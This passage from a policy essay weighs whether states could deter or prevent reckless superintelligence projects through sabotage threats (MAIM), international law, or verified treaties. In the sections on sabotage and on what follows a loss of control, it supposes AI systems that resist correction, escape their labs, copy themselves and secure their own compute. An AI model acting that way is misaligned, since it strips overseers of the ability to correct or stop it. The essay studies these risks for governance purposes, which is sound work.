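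Fear of an accident is the main reason to *force* a state to stop mostly when that state underestimates the risk, wants superintelligence more than its rivals fear it, or is racing because it fears someone else. The proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is designed partly for the first case. Its notes defend military action as a last resort because some governments may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

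In that case better evidence could replace a threat. If the racer thinks the risk is 5 percent and its rival thinks it is 50 percent, the racer expects to gain about 27 by going ahead, while its rival expects to lose 67. Convincing the racer that the risk is above 25 percent would end the project without a fight.

### When the two fears recommend different things

Helping a rival make its AI safer reduces the danger of an accident but makes the rival more likely to succeed. If help cut the chance of losing control from 30 to 10 percent, the expected harm from a rival's project would fall only from 53 to 40, because the rival would win in many of the cases where help prevented a disaster. The expected harm from an ally's project would fall from about 31 to 11. If domination were as bad as extinction, as the American government assumes in Katzke and Futerman's example, helping a rival would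 not reduce the expected harm at all.

Help could also make a rival more willing to build superintelligence. If the rival had a 50 percent chance of building it without help, the help would still reduce the expected harm as long as it did not raise that chance above about 67 percent. Rendall and colleagues are therefore right that states should want their rivals to avoid accidents, but only if those states regard a disaster as worse than defeat.

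A government that fears domination may also want to steal its rival's system, since two equal superintelligences might balance each other as two nuclear arsenals do. The theft would make domination less likely, but it would add a second system that could escape control. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent, almost twice the risk from a single system.

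### Bombing the other side's reactors

Governments have considered attacking a rival's dangerous technology before, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though much of what he wrote at the time called for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

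Other governments did attack rivals' nuclear programs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, joined by the United States. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear program.

The comparison suits the fear of domination better than the fear of an accident. In all these cases people worried that the other side would use its weapons, or use them as a shield for aggression. They were not worried that a bomb would go off by mistake in Beijing or Tehran. This difference affects what the cases can teach:

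- **The danger depended on a decision.** After 1964 the United States could still deter China's leaders from using their bomb. No threat can deter an accident that has already begun, so failing to stop a superintelligence in time might be a much costlier mistake.
- **The target had little reason to agree.** China wanted a bomb for its own security, and American fears were no reason to give it up. A state that lost control of its AI would be among the first victims.
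- **The target did not yet have nuclear weapons.** That was true of the Soviet Union when Russell made his proposals, and of China, Iraq and Iran. The two leading AI powers both have them.

Using force, even against a weaker country, can make a danger harder to monitor. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reported that after the June strikes, international inspectors lost access and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Losing sight of a project would be a particular problem for a government that feared an accident, because it would no longer know how carefully the work was being done.

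### Reactors and germs

Disputes over industrial hazards are closer to the fear of an accident because they often arise between friendly countries. In 2001 Ireland took the United Kingdom to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over a plant on the English coast that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland was afraid of pollution in the Irish Sea, not of British power. The tribunal did not stop the plant, but Druzin and colleagues report that it found "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them.

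In 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific, but the court refused. In a dissent that Druzin and colleagues cite, Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued that the state creating a danger should have to prove that its activity is safe, because it may hold most of the relevant information. AI developers likewise know far more about their unreleased systems than any foreign government does.

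After the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout across Europe in April 1986, governments agreed by September on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. An agreement reached after a permanent loss of control over AI would come too late.

Mirror bacteria may be a better parallel. These artificial organisms would have reversed molecular structures and could evade the immune defenses of humans and other living things. Nobody has made them, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that leading researchers have already called for a halt to the work. Like a runaway AI, they could spread across borders whatever their makers intended. But they offer no prospect of wealth or military supremacy, so a country gives up far less by not developing them.

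Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that Cold War methods fit only part of the problem, because nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, while most AI risk lacks these features. This describes an AI that has already escaped well, but it fits a superintelligence project less well as long as the project needs a huge data center, which has a fixed location and an owner.

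In these disputes, governments asked for information, went to court or wrote rules, but did not threaten to attack. They may have refrained only because the stakes were much lower than human extinction. The precedents do not rule out force against a more serious danger, but they support demands for information and precautions much more strongly.

### Is a dangerous project an attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack under Article 51. The United States and China can both veto Council resolutions, so a state that wanted to bomb either country's data centers would have to claim self-defense.

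Lawyers disagree about how early self-defense can begin. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* discusses the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was almost certainly illegal. He holds that a state can act in self-defense only if an enemy has already attacked or is about to, not if the enemy is developing a weapon it might use later. The article agrees about distant threats and notes that the Security Council took the same approach to the Osirak bombing. But it suggests that Israel may have a better defense in arguing that it was escalating an existing war with Iran. The United States and China are not at war, so neither could use that defense.

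Others interpret an imminent attack more broadly. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends Israel's strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Federica D'Alessandra says their legality depends on whether Iran was actively assembling a weapon, which could have justified striking in the "last window".

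The idea of a last window to act seems well suited to superintelligence, since people may be able to stop it only before it exists. But according to Middle East Eye, the usual test also requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike. A state about to lose control of its AI by accident does not intend to strike anyone.

An AI that had already escaped and was damaging other countries would raise a different question, whether a state can use force without meaning to. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) reports that most specialists think it cannot. On the most common view, a state violates the prohibition only if it means to use force against the state it harms. Even on a looser view, a missile launch caused by a technical fault does not count.

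Buchan disagrees, arguing that a state is responsible for the forcible effects it causes, whether or not it was at fault. He notes that when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". He also notes that Australia and New Zealand consider the "reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation, as well as the intended ones, when they judge whether it was a use of force. His evidence is mixed, since China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force.

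Buchan's argument concerns AI systems that a state uses in operations against or inside other countries, not research at home. If it also applied to research, a government that ignored repeated warnings would find it hard to call the resulting harm unexpected. Even then, other states would gain no right to strike first, because in his account a state breaks the rule only when the harm occurs. They also couldn't call the project an unlawful threat, because a threat requires intent.

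A government that threatens to bomb a data center, by contrast, does intend its threat, so the threat may be illegal even if the project is not. Cyberattacks might not avoid this problem, because a growing number of states think that disabling computers or deleting data can also be a use of force.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. This argument depends on the state seeking dominance, so it does not cover a careless state that wants to dominate nobody. Their expectation that norms will change as governments understand the danger may prove right, but it is a forecast about future law.

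*Article XII*, a draft treaty clause on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would change the law openly. Countries that joined would agree that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens them all, that self-defense may require acting first, and that they will not treat measured action against a violation as aggression. Their consent would strengthen the legal case for action against a member that cheated. But the clause also covers countries that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away their rights.

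### A duty to take precautions

The law on cross-border harm is better suited to a danger that nobody intends. States must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other countries. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the damage could be serious or irreversible. In the 1991 climate negotiations, a spokesman for small island states said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why countries should not wait for it.

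Each step of Druzin and colleagues' argument is open to dispute. They acknowledge that the jurist James Crawford's account of the precautionary principle can be read to mean that it permits precautions but does not require them. The scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle of law. Weeramantry had wanted the principle to shift the burden of proof, but the ICJ declined in 2010 to treat it that way. John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk, objects that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the danger.

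Even if the duty exists, other states could not use force to enforce it. They could respond to a breach with economic measures or take the racing state to court, but neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The duty would be more useful in diplomacy. An ally worried about an American project could claim a right to see the project's safety tests without accusing Washington of seeking world domination.

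## Would the threat of sabotage stop a dangerous project?

Courts and diplomats work slowly, and a superintelligence project might finish before they had much effect on it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government instead holds back from a dangerous project because it expects its rivals to sabotage it. Whether this would work depends on premises 4 and 5 of the argument, that other states can detect the danger and do something about it, and that the downsides of acting are smaller for them than the risk it removes.

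### How the threat would work

The regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. States watch one another's AI projects, mostly by spying.
2. A project nears a red line, an activity that would trigger a response from other states. The main one is an intelligence recursion.
3. Rivals threaten the government behind the project. If it carries on, they climb an escalation ladder: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, at the extreme, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.
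4. Governments foresee all this and hold back, so nobody has to climb the ladder.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states already have the means to sabotage a dangerous project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

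Deterrence by denial persuades a government that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that retaliation will outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial, but David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the highest steps on its escalation ladder amount to punishment. He adds that denial is usually more stable, provided that the threat is credible.

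Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the enemy does if it survives, and *I* the cost of striking. The strike pays only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 112. If the chance is 10 percent, victory has to be worth more than 9,010. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore make striking first pointless, and each side is safe as long as it waits.

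A state in an AI race has no such safety, because it can't strike back once it has lost to a rival's superintelligence. If the rival loses control, the state that waited is ruined too. It has to act before the project succeeds, which is why MAIM relies on prevention.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and retaliation that is almost certain to work. They conclude that most of these are either missing or doubtful under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

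They are right about retaliation. But prevention needs warning and reliable means even more than retaliation does, because sabotage that comes late or only half succeeds may achieve nothing, whereas a nuclear reply with the same flaws still destroys cities. Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because a government that cannot tell an attack from an ordinary fault, or does not know which activity provoked it, cannot know what it is supposed to stop.

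### Three claims and two conclusions

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restated the argument as three claims, with the United States as the country ahead and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
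3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

The argument leads to a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that threats or attacks will stop the United States from building superintelligence on its own. The recommendation is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because this is the safest likely path. Delaney thinks critics have often confused the two.

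Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each, so the prediction has about a 25 percent chance of coming true. Even someone who gave each claim 80 percent would put the prediction at only about 51 percent, because the argument needs all three to be true.

Fear of losing control affects how likely each claim is to be true. Delaney counts a takeover by a misaligned AI as another reason to accept the first claim, since it would leave China no better off than American domination would. This reason applies even if China trusts American intentions, but only if Chinese leaders believe in the danger. It also answers the objection to the second claim that a Chinese government confident of catching up quickly might see no need for sabotage to avoid domination. Catching up would not protect China if an American project lost control of its AI.

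Fear of an accident supports the third claim most, because a government that has this fear gives up less by backing down. It could even deny that it had backed down. Delaney suggests that Washington could say it was slowing for its own safety reasons. China would probably have to slow down too, because Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own.

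Judging the recommendation requires comparing three futures, not just these odds: the sabotage leads to nuclear war, the two countries agree to slow down, or the United States keeps racing without interference. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without the extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who considers alignment nearly impossible without a long pause may accept considerable military risk to get one.

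### Would rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold describes four difficulties.

Spies can most easily count chips, computing power and data centers, but these are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed for much less money than comparable American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts that intelligence agencies are too slow to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. A country whose spies copy a rival's plans to check its progress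 can also use those plans to catch up.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that even the best assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

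A government could therefore fail to notice a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. False alarms may be more common. Suppose a rival has 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous, and spies correctly classify 90 percent of each kind. They would find 9 of the dangerous projects but also wrongly flag 19 harmless ones. If the government attacked every flagged project, about two in three attacks would be mistakes.

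Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would produce the same fears without MAIM. They expect clearer communication and inspections to make those fears less dangerous. It is fair to say that a race without MAIM would not be calm, but a policy of sabotage raises the stakes of a mistake. A false alarm that might otherwise lead a government to spend more on AI or demand an explanation could instead lead to an attack. Arnold also fears that each side would expect the other to attack on suspicion and would try to attack first.

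It would be even harder to tell whether a project is careful. A data center running an intelligence recursion with strict safeguards uses much the same chips and electricity as one running it with none. The difference is in how thoroughly the staff test each system, who reads the results, and whether anyone has the authority to stop the work. An informant might report some of this, but the developers may not know whether their precautions are good enough. Abecassis notes that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that later improvements can extend its abilities in unforeseen ways.

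A threat to sabotage only reckless projects would be nearly impossible to carry out fairly. A threat against every attempt at recursive self-improvement, careful or not, is easier to apply. But developers then have no reason to expect that being careful will protect them, and safety work that slows a project leaves more time for someone to attack it.

### Are the red lines clear enough?

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and explain clearly where it is. Two require the threatening state to have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The last two require the threatened harm to outweigh the gains from crossing the line, and the target to act on what it stands to gain and lose.

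An intelligence recursion does badly on the first three. A state can move toward fully automated AI research in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. The necessary abilities also come from ordinary progress, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A red line at the end of this process would come very late, and if a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might have no time to identify it and respond.

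Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. If the line is still unclear, a government can learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it has crossed it. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly which intrusion would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that none would.

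Vague lines can deter, but these examples concern events that are hard to miss, such as a blackout across a continent or a fighter jet over Estonia. METR estimated in September 2026 that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. A rival must decide whether to object at 3, 5 or 10 times, using figures that the company itself can only estimate.

The expected length of a recursion is also not enough to determine whether a rival could act in time, because control could be lost before the recursion reaches superintelligence. Suppose a recursion takes 12 months to reach superintelligence, but its systems can resist correction after 6. A rival that needs 3 months to detect the recursion and 4 more to confirm the evidence, issue warnings and act would be in time to prevent domination but a month too late to prevent a loss of control.

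Abecassis's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can observe those more easily, and a state that never gathered the hardware could not begin a recursion. This would delay other benefits of AI. Governments would also have to make their threats while the danger was still remote, when it would be hardest to persuade anyone, including their own citizens, that bombing a chip factory was proportionate.

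Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and suggest that inspections could make them enforceable. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed threatening sabotage to obtain those inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when its threat applied. The plan is not entirely circular, since ordinary spying could provide enough evidence for the first demands. The alternative Abecassis describes is to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in, which he regards as unprecedented and close to blackmail.

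### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an attack on a training run might destroy only the work done since the last good copy. They can also repair or replace damaged machines. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, probably the most famous act of cyber sabotage. The computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, but it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises he knows of, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both keep advancing at a slower pace. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project.

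Physical attacks might do more, but there are many targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an earlier critique of MAIM that he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They judged that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had a deeper objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose rivals destroy it, so the threat gives a government little reason to stop voluntarily. In symbols, let *V* be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, *K* what it would spend on trying, and *d* the chance that sabotage defeats the attempt. Trying is worthwhile if

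(1 − *d*) × *V* > *K*.

If *V* is 100 and *K* is 5, giving up is the better choice only if sabotage succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. A cautious government might give up at a lower rate, because an expensive project that will almost certainly fail is hard to defend at home. Fear of losing control would also lower *V*. If the government saw a 50 percent chance of a disaster half as bad as success would be good, *V* would fall to 25 and the threshold would fall to 80 percent.

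Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat would push that state toward less risky methods than a recursion and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least learn that it was determined to proceed. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state that expected these consequences would go ahead.

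Sabotage that delayed superintelligence without preventing it could still reduce the risk of losing control, but only if somebody used the time to make AI safer. Developers who had lost six months to sabotage might cut their testing to catch up. A saboteur that was also racing to build superintelligence might use those six months to overtake them, and would then be the developer most likely to lose control of its AI.

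A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model arguably counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft does not slow the rival's project, so it helps only against the risk that the rival becomes dominant, not the risk that it loses control of its AI.

### Would a strike be worse than the danger?

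Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

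*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a government to attack anyway. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarized the study as finding that a race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI". It added that advisers who inform leaders about how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. MAIM has the same difficulty, because leaders will not make a credible threat unless they believe in the danger, and that belief may make them ready to start a war.

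Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rational states would escalate anyway if nothing else restrained the race, and that an escalation ladder that starts with mild steps gives them time to negotiate. They and their colleagues also want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would probably help, but they leave open the question in premise 5, whether a state that has reached the most severe steps should strike.

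Some invented numbers show what that depends on. Suppose that a foreign project has a 20 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, which counts as 100 units of harm. A strike has a 60 percent chance of causing a long delay. If it does, the developers use the time for safety work, and the risk falls to 10 percent. If it does not, they hurry on at a protected site, and the risk rises to 25 percent. The chance of losing control after a strike is then

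0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25% = 16%.

The strike also has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which the attacking government considers 40 percent as bad as losing control. This risk adds 2 units of expected harm, bringing the total to 18 with the strike, compared with 20 without it. Each later row of the table changes one number in this example.

| Case | Chance of losing control | Total expected harm |
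|---|---|---|
| No strike | 20% | 20 |
| Strike, as described | 16% | 18 |
| Only a 40 percent chance of a long delay | 19% | 21 |
| Nobody uses the delay for safety work | 22% | 24 |
| A 15 percent chance of nuclear war | 16% | 22 |
| Nuclear war is as bad as losing control | 16% | 21 |

The strike reduces the total risk in only one of these five cases, and only slightly. More pessimistic assumptions about AI would favor it. If the project had a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster, and a successful strike cut that to 10 percent, the government could accept a much greater chance of war. The case for striking also depends on what the developers do afterwards, which the attacker does not control. In the fourth row, the strike makes a loss of control more likely, even without counting the risk of war.

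False alarms further weaken the case for a strike. In the original example, the strike removes 4 units of expected harm and adds 2 through the risk of war. If only about a third of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of 200 projects, a strike removes about 1.3 units on average but still adds 2.

Covert sabotage may do nearly as well at much less risk. Suppose it causes a long delay only 20 percent of the time, leaves the danger unchanged when it fails, and has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war. The total is then 18.2. But this works partly because the developers do not notice the failed attempts and so do not hurry in response, and sabotage cannot act as a deterrent if nobody notices it.

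A government racing to build superintelligence can ignore a threat of sabotage if it knows that a strike would leave the attacker worse off. The threat is easier to believe if the attacker fears domination as well as an accident, because it then has more to gain from striking. If the attacker fears only an accident, its threat would be credible mainly when the danger was large and obvious, and by then the racing government would have strong reasons of its own to stop.

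Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, further attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Sabotage would then happen, but how far it went would depend on a war that had other causes.

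### Could the threat make an accident more likely?

A government that fears sabotage can give up its project, but it can also hide the project, protect it or finish it sooner. Hiding, protecting or speeding up the project could each make a loss of control more likely.

The most dangerous effect of threatening sabotage may be haste. Mazarr and his colleagues have argued that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, developers who expect an attack have a reason to finish before it comes. Arnold expects the threat to also encourage states to hide their progress or lie about it, since a state that appears far behind is less likely to become a target. A secret project would have fewer outside experts to notice its mistakes.

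Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could resist MAIM altogether by protecting its AI projects, making them hard for outsiders to understand, and committing in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good communication about red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening is slow and expensive, which would make a project less competitive, and that rivals would take it as evidence of hostile intent. They also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation.

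But many of the same measures protect against accidents. A developer might cut a dangerous system off from the internet to stop it from escaping, which would also make it harder for rivals to monitor. Guarding models against theft by terrorists might also shut out foreign spies. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would hide projects from rivals and leave those rivals with only violent ways to interfere. Whatever its effect on stability, weaker security would leave a way for a dangerous model to get out of the laboratory.

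Sabotage can also directly make a project less safe. Delaney mentions that China might plant malicious code in American systems, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust its own models for military use. This distrust might make the developers more careful. But if they did not find the code, they would be running an AI that behaved in ways they had not planned, which is the problem the sabotage was supposed to prevent.

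### After control is gone

Once a loss of control has begun, the threat of sabotage has failed, and carrying it out may be useless. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an opponent that perceives threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI may not do this. If it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, even physical force may have little effect.

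There could be a period in between when the system has escaped human control but still depends on a few data centers. Shutting those down quickly might be the last chance to stop it. The government that owned them would probably want to shut them down too and could act faster than a foreign attacker, unless it did not know about the problem or the system had blocked it. Foreign help would be valuable then, and would work best if the government asked for it.

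MAIM discourages a government from asking for help, because admitting that its AI is out of control tells every rival that it has crossed the red line. The government might expect rivals to launch missiles rather than help, so it may try to fix the problem quietly and lose the days in which others could have helped. States could reduce this danger by promising not to attack a country that reports an accident promptly and lets others help contain it, but such a promise would be hard to keep in a panic. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends more modest preparations: a way of studying rogue AI on isolated machines, better secrecy about how defenders detect malicious systems, and teams and resources that are ready before an AI escapes.

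### Alternatives from 2026

In early 2026 Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence gathering, including its ability to notice signs of a loss of control, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society and AI infrastructure better able to withstand attacks and accidents, through measures such as cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and hiding and dispersing data centers.

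Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by making a first strike official policy. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest. He thinks a series of separate misuses and loss-of-control incidents, some of them severe, is more likely.

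Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal in another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Like Mazarr, they would make the AI ecosystem more resilient. They would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities.

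Both strategies would probably make a war over AI less likely than MAIM would, and resilience would limit the damage from accidents that people can still contain. They offer much less protection against a permanent loss of control. Stronger power grids and better backups would not restore control over a superintelligence, and a country that had hidden and dispersed its data centers to protect them from missiles might find it harder to shut them all down itself. If Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, a promise not to interfere would also keep other states from stopping a reckless recursion, even if they could see it happening.

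Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect a standoff based on espionage and sabotage to last indefinitely. They hope it would hold for some years, and that governments tired of guessing about one another's projects would accept inspections. The threat of sabotage would then remain as a way to enforce an agreement.

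## Could states agree to hold back, and check that others do?

An agreement has to meet the same two conditions as sabotage. Each government must be able to tell whether the others are complying (premise 4), and the agreement must be worth more to each government than the AI it gives up (premise 5). The second condition looks easier to meet for a treaty than for a missile strike, because signing a treaty does not risk a nuclear war. But a treaty also restrains the countries that sign it, and a country that complies while a rival cheats could end up worse off than if it had never signed.

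### What the proposals would forbid

The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence but sets no limits and names no inspectors or penalties. In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that governments hold a global convention on how to govern an intelligence explosion, where negotiators would settle most of the terms. Two other proposals are much more detailed.

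The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where MAIM's critic David Abecassis works, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), anyone training a model with more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and nobody could use more than 10²⁴. That ceiling is low, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

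*AI 2040 Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) presents a year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the main steps. The United States and China find and register nearly all AI chips, then let companies train better models up to a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most capable humans and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

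| | October 2025 statement | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that would make AI much more capable or cheating easier | Training above a ceiling that rises over time, and secret AI research |
| Who checks | Nobody named | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body and both countries' spies | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centers |
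| What happens to a violator | Nothing specified | Closer monitoring, then sanctions, and in the last resort a cyber or military attack | It loses its newest data centers, which stand where its rival can reach them |
| When it ends | When scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | After alignment research has succeeded for years, perhaps decades from now | When researchers are very sure of alignment, around 2040 |

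MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether governments should let AI improve while they wait. The AI Futures Project expects that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so, as arms treaties have, and leave the world in another race with alignment still unsolved. Its plan depends on AI systems that nobody fully trusts yet doing useful alignment research. In its draft, MIRI calls that an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on.

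*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of crude limits on computing that also restrict safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These figures are guesses by one person who helped write Plan A. Suppose a government can either get the crude limits for certain or try for the full plan, with no slowdown if it fails. On these figures, it should try for the full plan only if the chance of success is above 40 percent.

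### Counting the chips

Both plans start with hardware. People can copy data and algorithms in secret, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them.

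| What inspectors count | How they observe it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Inspections at a few factories, sales records | Smuggled chips, output from an undeclared factory |
| Existing chips | Declarations, customer records, informants | Small stocks in private hands |
| Data centers | Satellite images, electricity use, short-notice visits | Small sites, or sites inside plants that already use a lot of power |
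| Training runs | Reports from developers, records of the data that chips exchange | Runs below the reporting limit, training disguised as ordinary use |

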